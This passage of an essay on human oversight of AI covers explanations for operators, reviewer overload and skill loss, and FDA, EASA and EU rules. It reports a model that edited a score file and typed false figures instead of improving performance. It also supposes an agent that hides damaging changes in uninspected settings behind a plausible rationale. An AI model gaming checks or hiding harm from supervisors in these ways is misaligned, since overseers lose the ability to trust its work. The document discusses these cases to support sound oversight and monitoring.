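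**The system's aims are in doubt.** If an operator can check everything that matters, the system's aims make no difference. An operator who can check a planned path against a map, for example, can reject one that crosses a wall even if the AI is malicious. But the supervisor of a software agent usually checks only part of its work. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a company's systems, and the supervisor inspects the 90 that affect program code but not the 10 that affect settings. An accidental error that is equally likely to be in any of the changes has a 90% chance of being among those he inspects. An agent trying to do damage could confine it to the settings, which he doesn't inspect.

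Here the supervisor does need to know why the agent acted, because good results on the checked part no longer tell him much about the rest. But the agent's own rationale is least reliable in this case, because an agent that hides a harmful change can also write a sensible-sounding reason for it.

An operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The chain of thought can provide some, even when it is not fully faithful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor doesn't need a perfect record of the computation, only text that tends to differ when the model is misbehaving. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents involved in the Hugging Face hack if it had been running. That is the company's own untested judgement. Such monitoring also becomes less useful as models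 get better at controlling what they write.

Patterns of activity inside a model may reveal what its written account leaves out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false figures. Researchers trained another model to write subtly sabotaged code, and its patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active even on ordinary requests. The researchers knew what was wrong with this second model before they looked. Finding no suspicious patterns in an unfamiliar model would not prove that its aims were good.

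A supervisor can't do this sort of analysis while an agent is working. Specialists have to examine the agent before the supervisor uses it, and an automatic monitor has to alert him while it runs. If neither can give him good reason to trust the agent, he should restrict it to actions he can check or undo.

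## What operators have the time and skill to check

A supervisor who restricts an agent to actions he can check has to know how much he can check. The experiments described so far are a poor guide, because most of their participants were lay people with a few dozen cases and nothing else to do, while a controller has other aircraft to watch and an analyst has more alerts coming in. Operators also know far more about their work than those participants knew about their tasks, but they can lose that knowledge if an AI does the work for long enough.

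### Sixty alerts an hour

Suppose an AI sorts the security alerts on a company's network into attacks and false alarms, and sends an analyst 60 verdicts an hour. She needs 90 seconds to check one against the network's records, so she can check 40 and has to accept the other 20 unread. If 3 of the 60 verdicts are wrong and she chooses at random which to check, she misses one on average. The chance that all three are among the 40 she checks is only 29%:

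(40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) ≈ 0.29

This assumes that she never takes a break and that every check of a wrong verdict reveals the error.

If an explanation directs her to the right line in the records and cuts each check to 60 seconds, she can check everything. If it only gives her more to read, and each check takes 120 seconds, she gets through 30 verdicts and misses 1.5 errors on average. A slower check can still be worthwhile if it is more thorough. Forty checks that each have a 60% chance of revealing an error that is there will find 1.2 of the three on average, and so will 30 checks with an 80% chance. An explanation that adds 30 seconds to each check therefore has to make her a third more likely to spot an error for her to find as many as she would without it.

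She could also check the alerts with the lowest confidence scores first, instead of choosing at random, if wrong verdicts tend to have low scores. If software can settle 20 of the alerts beyond doubt, she has time to check the other 40.

### What controllers want during live traffic

Air traffic controllers seem well aware of this limit. The eight whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed had 7.8 years of experience on average, and three were instructors. They most often wanted explanations to help them write reports and inform supervisors, but they ranked these purposes least important, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5 out of 11. Making sure the advice was safe ranked highest, with a median of 1.5. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, as one would expect with only eight people.

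They did want explanations when they doubted that the advice was safe, or when the AI favoured one aircraft for no apparent reason. They were less keen in other live situations. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, and one said that rejected advice mostly needs no explanation. When they were unsure whether to trust a new system, five of the eight thought an explanation unnecessary because they would distrust the explanation too. Several asked for brief, optional explanations, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic on the radar. One wanted any explanation to appear at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert.

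Seven of the eight wanted no explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. This saves time, but a controller and an adviser may agree because both have the same wrong speed for an aircraft. The controller would then have no reason to press the button for an explanation.

### Trials and designs in aviation

SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, has funded several trials of advice with explanations. ARTIMATION, the project that showed controllers bar charts of take-off delays, also tested three displays for resolving conflicts between aircraft. The first showed only the proposed solution. The second showed the solutions the algorithm had explored, coloured green or red by quality. The third added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and advice on what to do if the controller acted late. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred the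 first display. They also describe MAHALO, a project that varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own approach and how much the display revealed, and found that only the match affected the results.

A preference for the bare solution doesn't show that controllers make better decisions with it. Because controllers had complained about the bar charts, Fennedy and colleagues suspect that these explanations contained the wrong information.

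In a third project, TAPAS, controllers from Spain's air navigation service tried two prototypes, one for managing traffic flow and one for resolving conflicts. *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service, quotes the project's coordinator as impressed by how well users accepted the prototypes, but gives no figures. He compared their advice to chess moves, some of which need no explanation while others need a lot. Beyond a certain point, he said, further explanation is too complex to help, and users have to trust the logic. His view is close to London's case for relying on tested performance, although TAPAS was set up to make AI explainable.

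Designers have responded by letting controllers decide how much to read. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. In the paper's example, one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. The third speeds up, so the assistant moves its landing ahead of the take-off. If the controller asks why, the assistant replies that the gap for the take-off has become too small. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* (Venditti, Minaskan Karabid and colleagues, 2025) arranges these explanations in levels of increasing detail that controllers can open one after another.

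In the first validation exercise, users found the purpose of some explanation levels unclear, and some participants missed the arrows that signalled a change in the order. Explanations on request can't help controllers who miss such a change, because they don't know to ask.

A newer SESAR project, CODA, varies how much the assistant does. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues describe three modes in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026). In the first, the assistant only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The mode depends on traffic, workload and estimates of the controller's state, possibly from physiological signals such as brain activity. The display gives short reasons and always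 shows who is responsible for each task.

If a busy controller overlooks a message in the second mode, nothing happens, but in the third mode the action goes ahead. She is most likely to overlook a message when there is most reason for the assistant to take over. Veyrié and colleagues limit this risk by giving the assistant only non-critical tasks and leaving the separation of aircraft to the controller. They developed the design in workshops with expert controllers and do not report testing whether it improves performance.

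### Showing plans, reasons and expected results

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked what a system should display continuously while it works. They want to preserve situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the most prominent answer, the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. It has three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

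1. what the agent plans to do
2. why it chose that plan
3. what it expects to happen, and how likely that is.

In the runway example, the first level is the advice to delay B by 30 seconds. The second adds that B is 60 seconds behind A and the required gap is 90 seconds. The third adds that B should land at 390 seconds, give or take 10.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with an agent that suggested plans for defending a perimeter. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, reports their results.

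| Information added | Correct use of the agent's plans | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 11% higher | 12% higher |
| Uncertainty | 2% higher | 14% higher |

Correct use rose clearly only when the researchers added reasons, but correct rejection rose both times. Most explanations in earlier experiments did worse, often leading people to accept more of both the AI's right and wrong answers. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a report that Chen co-wrote, that the display helps because people can check the agent's picture of the situation against their own and see where the agent is wrong.

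Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that each decision in these tests concerned a static situation, unaffected by earlier decisions. In a controller's work, the order she approves now determines which gaps she has ten minutes later.

It is unclear whether revealing more about a system increases its operators' workload. The National Academies cite one study in which information about uncertainty increased workload, and five publications reporting that people did not feel their workload increase when systems revealed more. But an experiment that finds no significant increase may have been too small to detect one. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of Chen's model for the US nuclear industry and called the workload results mostly weak and statistically insignificant. One experiment found large effects, but only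 on some aspects of workload.

They concluded that nobody had validated the model as a whole. Performance and trust only sometimes improved from level to level as predicted, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also assigned the same kind of information to different levels, so two experiments on "level 2" might have tested different displays. The National Academies were more positive. They cited a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies, which found that transparency helps to counter the problems people have when automation has left them out of touch with a task.

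These conclusions are compatible because displays that reveal more can help overall even if Chen's three levels don't predict which displays will help, or by how much. A designer still has to test a particular display with the people who will use it. Jamieson and Skraaning draw a similar lesson from twenty years of realistic simulator studies, in which human-factors models were of little use for predicting performance.

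In experiments on nuclear control rooms, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits of transparency when the display showed what automation was doing to individual components of the plant. A third experiment, on automation that carried out the steps of a procedure, failed to reproduce them. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that what works for components will work for agents. A single component may be easier to follow than a series of actions in which each depends on the last, and an AI agent's work is much more like the procedure.

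### Before the shift or after it

Operators who are too busy for explanations during an event could get them before or after it. The National Academies committee distinguished a live display of what a system is doing from an explanation of why it did it. In its opinion, operators under time pressure will mostly decide from the live display, while explanations will improve their understanding for next time. Other researchers cited in the committee's report argue that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI at all, so it has to be made understandable in training and briefings, or in reviews afterwards.

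Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight air traffic controllers, who all said that explanations had been very important in their training. Instructors would pause the simulator to explain a complex situation, which they could not do with real aircraft. Two controllers said they would rather wait until after the operation to learn why the AI had treated similar conflicts differently. For reviews, controllers suggested attaching explanations to radar recordings so that they could see the traffic each explanation referred to.

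A briefing can also save time on every later check by telling controllers where the adviser tends to fail, for instance in changing wind.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when pilots are not briefed. As Skraaning and colleagues recount, the aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. Boeing added MCAS, conventional control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The company assumed pilots would never need to intervene, and left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving from older models. On both flights a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots fought against a system they could not understand. An hour of training beforehand would have taken no time from the flight, whereas an explanation given in the cockpit might have come too late.

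Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that operators should be told about everything automation does. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without informing the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. They also mention a 2009 experiment in a nuclear simulator, in which showing operators how the automation worked overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks. Operators most need a briefing on automation they may have to overrule.

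Briefings go out of date when the system changes. The National Academies note that developers can update software remotely with little notice to the operator, and that some systems continue to learn. A controller who has learned to check the adviser in changing wind could be checking it in the wrong conditions after an update.

Reviews come too late to change the decision they examine, but they can supply the outcome feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments. If the security analyst learns at the end of her shift which of the 20 unread verdicts were wrong, she can better choose which ones to read the next day, but someone has to find time to check them.

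### Losing the skill to check

Checking takes skill as well as time, and operators keep a skill by using it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and needs help.

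A more reliable system can make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a controller handles 50 pieces of advice a day. If 1 in 50 is wrong, she encounters one mistake a day on average, but if 1 in 1,000 is wrong, she encounters one about every 20 working days. If she overlooks it, she may never find out. She also gets less practice at the task. After a year of approving landing sequences, she may be slower to spot a bad one because she has not had to work them out herself.

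Mitchell and colleagues conclude that, for people who oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on lost skills, reduced vigilance and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI heavily, including a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Some of this evidence comes from people who delegated a task, not people whose job was to supervise, and some consists of developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive. The evidence makes the claim plausible, but does not establish how fast supervisors lose their skills or whether those who keep practising lose them at all.

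People may adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise a series of actions as it works. That is harder, but people may still learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that better explanations can't solve the problem by replacing expertise, because reading an explanation critically takes the same expertise that heavy use of AI may wear away.

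They recommend that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI. A controller, for example, could spend an hour in the simulator working out landing orders herself. This takes working time, which a company that bought the AI to save time may be reluctant to give up.

### Supervising software agents

An agent's supervisor can lack both the time and the skill to check its work. He has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses and the files it changes, which arrive faster than he can read them. Many agents also stop to ask permission, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Some experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

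If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

They list remedies for both developers and employers. Some reduce what the supervisor has to read:

- Fixed limits define what the agent may do without asking, so that it interrupts only for decisions that need a person.
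- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together, so that the supervisor can judge related actions side by side.
- Software checks whatever doesn't require judgement.

Other proposals are meant to keep the operator alert, such as having him record his own view before he sees the agent's recommendation. The experiments on cognitive forcing suggest that this won't work reliably. Mitchell and colleagues' better ideas don't depend on how alert he feels. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and make sure that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

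They also propose testing supervisors by planting known errors in an agent's output. When real mistakes are rare, planted ones give supervisors practice and show whether they are still paying attention. Measuring how well a supervisor catches errors takes a fair number of planted ones, because someone who catches only half of all errors still has about a 5% chance of catching at least 8 out of 10. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, and software has to remove any that the supervisor misses before they do damage.

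Employers could also look for warning signs in ordinary work, such as a supervisor who spends less and less time on each review but approves as much as before. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. A supervisor who knows the software is timing him can also leave a page open without reading it. The paper argues for these remedies but reports no trial of them together.

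### Reviewers at one software company

The best evidence on how people cope with an AI's growing output comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the loan experiment. They studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

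| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows give growth relative to early 2025. The load on each reviewer doubled, and most of the extra work went into silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts a change without writing anything. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

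The totals suggest that reviewers ran out of time, although the percentages alone could look like carelessness. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 later. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers may also have read some changes carefully and approved them without comment, so the share that someone really examined could be higher than 21%.

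It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or human reviewers may never have caught much. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slower one. The company was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, so other companies may not see the same growth in output.

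The company measured merged pull requests, which captured the extra output but not the decline in review. He and colleagues advise companies to also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, track the code that people no longer read, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Otherwise, that decision can depend on how many other changes are waiting and how tired the reviewer is.

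## Responsibility and the rules on what operators must be shown

A reviewer at that software company who approves a change without reading it is still recorded as having approved it. Many organisations rely on such records. A person makes the final decision, whatever an AI recommends, and is held responsible if it goes wrong. One argument for explanations is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for these decisions if they could not examine the grounds for the recommendation.

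### Blame without control

We don't normally blame people for outcomes they could not foresee or prevent. An operator who gets an opaque conclusion can accept or reject it, but she may have no way to tell good advice from bad. If she has to answer for the result, she is blamed for something she could not control. So anyone who wants to hold her responsible must let her examine the grounds for the conclusion. MYCIN's developers made much the same argument about physicians.

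Suppose again that the runway adviser has the wrong speed for B. If the display shows only "Delay B by 30 seconds", B lands too close behind A, and the incident report names the controller who gave the instruction. If the display had also shown the speed, she could have compared it with the radar, and it would be reasonable to ask why she didn't.

One objection is that people routinely act responsibly on information they can't check. Pilots trust altimeters without opening them. A physician prescribes based on a potassium result without repeating the test, and a general practitioner follows a cardiologist's opinion that she couldn't have reached herself. If the altimeter is wrong, we blame whoever maintained it. On this view, an operator is responsible only for whether it was reasonable to rely on the source, and good test results can make it reasonable.

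Defenders of explanation can reply that these examples work because somebody else has accepted part of the responsibility. The laboratory calibrated its machine and is responsible for the result, and the cardiologist answers questions and can lose her licence. The potassium result is also only one fact among several, so the physician still has to use her judgement, whereas the recommendation "give this drug" replaces the judgement she is supposed to be responsible for. An AI's recommendation is more like the cardiologist's opinion than the potassium result, but the AI can't be held responsible for it.

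The reply supports the weaker conclusion that blame should fall on whoever has control, not that operators must always see the grounds for the advice. Either the operator must be able to check the advice, or somebody else must have tested the system and accept responsibility when it fails under the conditions they tested. If an employer provides neither but still requires the operator's signature, the signature only gives the employer somebody to blame.

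Some explanations make the operator's position worse. If the adviser adds a fluent rationale that she can't check, she has no more control than before, but an investigator can now point out that she was given the reasons. Checkable grounds don't help either if she has no time to check them, so the security analyst who can check only 40 of 60 verdicts has no control over the other 20.

### Clinical software in the United States

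US law on clinical software comes close to this weaker conclusion. It doesn't order developers to explain anything. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress instead offered them an exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but title 21 of the U.S. Code excludes software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
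2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold legally, but it remains a device, and the developer may need FDA clearance or approval first. The law therefore accepts either grounds for a recommendation that the clinician can review or oversight by a regulator.

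The first two criteria treat instruments in the same way. Exempt software may use a potassium level in a patient's record, which FDA counts as medical information, but software that turns the instrument's signal into that level is a device. The physician can trust the number because FDA oversees the software that produced it. Under the image rule, no explanation could exempt an AI that reads chest X-rays.

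FDA interprets the fourth criterion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version issued on 6 January. It recommends that developers give the clinician:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the information it needs about a patient, with instructions for obtaining it
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results
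- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The first three items describe the system and would be the same for every patient. Only the last concerns a particular recommendation, and two of FDA's examples show that it can determine whether a program counts as a device. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for evidence that fits the patient's diagnosis and demographics. One ranks cancer drugs. It identifies the full reports of the studies, summarises how strong each one is and points out which of them best match the patient. FDA considers it exempt. The other ranks treatments for depression. It shows which patient information it used, but it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so FDA considers it a device.

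An oncologist who uses the first program might open the best-matching study and find that everyone in it was under 60, while her patient is 82. A psychiatrist who uses the second can confirm that the program has the right patient details but has to trust the ranking. The oncologist can check whether the evidence concerns patients like hers, but even she can't verify that the drug will work, because that is a forecast.

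FDA sets a less useful standard in another example, in which a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails partly because it gives the clinician no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A developer might try to supply this information as a list of feature scores, but many of the experiments with such lists did not find that they helped people catch wrong advice. FDA says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", but it does not routinely ask them to show that clinicians notice the software's mistakes.

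FDA also reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a prioritised list of treatments, but not software that issues a specific directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not enforce the rules for devices against software that recommends just that one, provided it meets the other criteria. Offering a prioritised list differs considerably from Miller's evaluative AI, which need not recommend anything, but it still gives the clinician alternatives to compare.

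### Urgent decisions

In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and because urgency makes over-reliance more likely. Software that alerts staff to sepsis or a stroke is therefore a device, however well it explains its output. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't.

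Until this year, FDA attached this limit to the third criterion. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the revision moved it to the fourth and left the overall approach unchanged. The new position makes more sense because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, which is what the third criterion is about, but urgency can prevent anyone from reviewing its basis.

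Covington also points out that FDA has still not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical. A better test would be whether the operator has time to check the explanation. A controller can confirm in seconds that 390 minus 300 is 90, and a nurse can confirm almost as quickly that a patient's record lists an allergy to a drug. FDA includes allergy warnings among its examples of exempt functions. A blanket rule for urgent decisions therefore denies the exemption to some software whose explanations operators could check in time. The rule is still a sensible default, because that software then faces FDA oversight rather than a ban.

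The fourth criterion is also limited because it concerns what the developer intends, not what clinicians do. A hospital could give a physician 60 exempt recommendations an hour, leaving her no time to review most of them. As a partial safeguard, the U.S. Code lets the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. In making that finding, the secretary must consider the setting in which professionals use the software and whether they have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for its recommendations. But this process requires a published notice, at least 30 days of public comment and a final order, so it is suited to dangerous products rather than short periods of heavy workload.

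### Explanation and conversation in aviation

EASA considers an explanation relevant if the operator can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. This idea would suit the argument from responsibility well. EASA does not set a length or level of detail for such an explanation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks only that the level of explanation fit the "safety and operational context". A controller with six minutes would need a few figures, while a maintenance engineer with a grounded aircraft could use several pages.

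Its 2024 concept paper is more specific about conversation, a subject that FDA's guidance doesn't cover. A system that collaborates with a person should be able to propose alternatives and support its own positions, which includes choosing what information to offer as argument. EASA then sets objectives for systems that converse in ordinary spoken language:

- The system should acknowledge what it takes the user to want, so that the user can easily notice a wrong interpretation.
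- It should watch the user's replies and actions for signs that she has misunderstood.
- When there has been a misunderstanding, it should be able to resolve it, for instance by repeating the message, adding context or giving its reasons.
- It should not interrupt other conversations or tasks, except with a message of higher priority.
- It should inform the user about its abilities and limits, because its human-like speech can give her too much confidence in it.

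The first objective addresses a weakness of TalkToModel, which could give a correct answer to the wrong question. The second goes further than any system described so far. EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, in which the listener doesn't recover the literal meaning, from misinterpretation, in which the listener wrongly fills in what the speaker left out. Suppose the adviser says "delay the second one by 30". A controller who can't hear the end of the sentence because of static has misunderstood. A controller who hears every word but thinks "the second one" means aircraft C has misinterpreted, and the adviser could notice the error when she calls C.

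The adviser would be much worse at detecting its own mistakes. If it has the wrong speed for B and a controller gives a different instruction because she has seen the right speed, the adviser would treat her instruction as a misunderstanding and repeat its bad advice with more emphasis. EASA's objectives would work better if they also required such a system to ask whether the user had information it lacked.

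EASA also discusses a restricted spoken language with a fixed vocabulary and word order, like the one controllers and pilots use on the radio. It makes errors easier to spot, but the user has to remember the commands, and it is less flexible than ordinary speech. A fixed form such as "Reason, B, speed" could still give the controller the figure she needs to check, and it leaves the system little room to persuade her.

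EASA's conference paper takes a similar position to US law on AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the organisation may not have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for the job. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Here too, verification of each output and evidence about the system can substitute for each other. Checking the adviser's subtraction with the adviser's own arrival times would not count, because the verification must be independent.

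None of this is binding yet. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent during the operation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, one option there is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors the operation in place of a human. That would remove the operator who is blamed without having control, but somebody would still have to answer for the outcome, and EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask who that is.

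### The EU AI Act

The AI Act affects aviation through EASA, which wrote its November proposal in response. The Act affects the loan officer more directly, because it treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must also cover any features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

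Under Article 14, the person who oversees the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

Suppose a system gives an applicant a risk score of 82. According to the instructions, 40% of applicants who scored above 80 in tests defaulted, and the scores are less accurate for the self-employed. The officer can press a button to reject the score. On a narrow reading of the two articles, this may be enough, since she can interpret the score and override it. But if the system has read the applicant's yearly income as 4,000 instead of 40,000, nothing on her screen shows the error, so she has no reason to override the score. On a broader reading, she can't interpret the score correctly without knowing which income it is based on. The broader reading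 fits the argument from responsibility better, and showing the inputs would take the developer very little work.

Article 86 gives the applicant, rather than the officer, a right to an explanation. People adversely affected by certain significant decisions based on high-risk systems can ask the organisation to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant may therefore receive reasons that the officer did not see when she decided. A bank that expects such requests has some incentive to buy a system that shows the reasons for its output, but it could instead have someone write the explanation afterwards.

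The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Military principles

Military policy uses "traceable" where civilian rules tend to use "explainable". In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the traceability principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. NATO's 2021 AI strategy included a similar principle of "explainability and traceability".

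These principles would help an investigator find out why a targeting system chose the wrong building. They are little help to the officer who has to approve the target, because documentation of a system's training data doesn't tell him whether today's image shows enemy fighters. The US directive on autonomous weapons, which the department revised in 2023, addresses his situation more directly. It required designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. But an officer can understand every control without knowing why the system chose a particular target.

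### Comparing the duties

| Rule | What it mainly asks for | Grounds for a particular output |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | A basis the clinician can review | Yes; otherwise the software is a device |
| EASA's guidance | Information the operator can use to assess a decision | Yes, but not binding |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A description of the system and its limits | Only where applicable |
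| AI Act, Article 14 | A person able to interpret and override outputs | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Yes, after the decision |
| US and NATO military principles | Understanding and documentation of the system | No |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Human judgement over the use of force | No |

Only the US exemption and EASA's guidance clearly call for something the operator could use to check a particular recommendation. Article 13 and the military principles mainly call for a description of the system. Article 14 and the weapons directive mainly emphasise having a capable person in the process. A signature alone satisfies neither, but an organisation could meet much of either with training, clear controls and a way to stop the system. EASA's conference paper warns against that approach, since simply placing a human "in the loop"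 is not enough.

Regulators could test whether the operator has control instead of inferring it from what the screen shows. They could require the developer to give representative operators a mix of right and wrong advice, on the real display and at the pace of real work, and to report how much of each they accept. If operators reject nine out of ten pieces of wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice, it is fair to ask a controller why she accepted a wrong one. The investigator should question the people who designed her job first if operators reject only one in ten.
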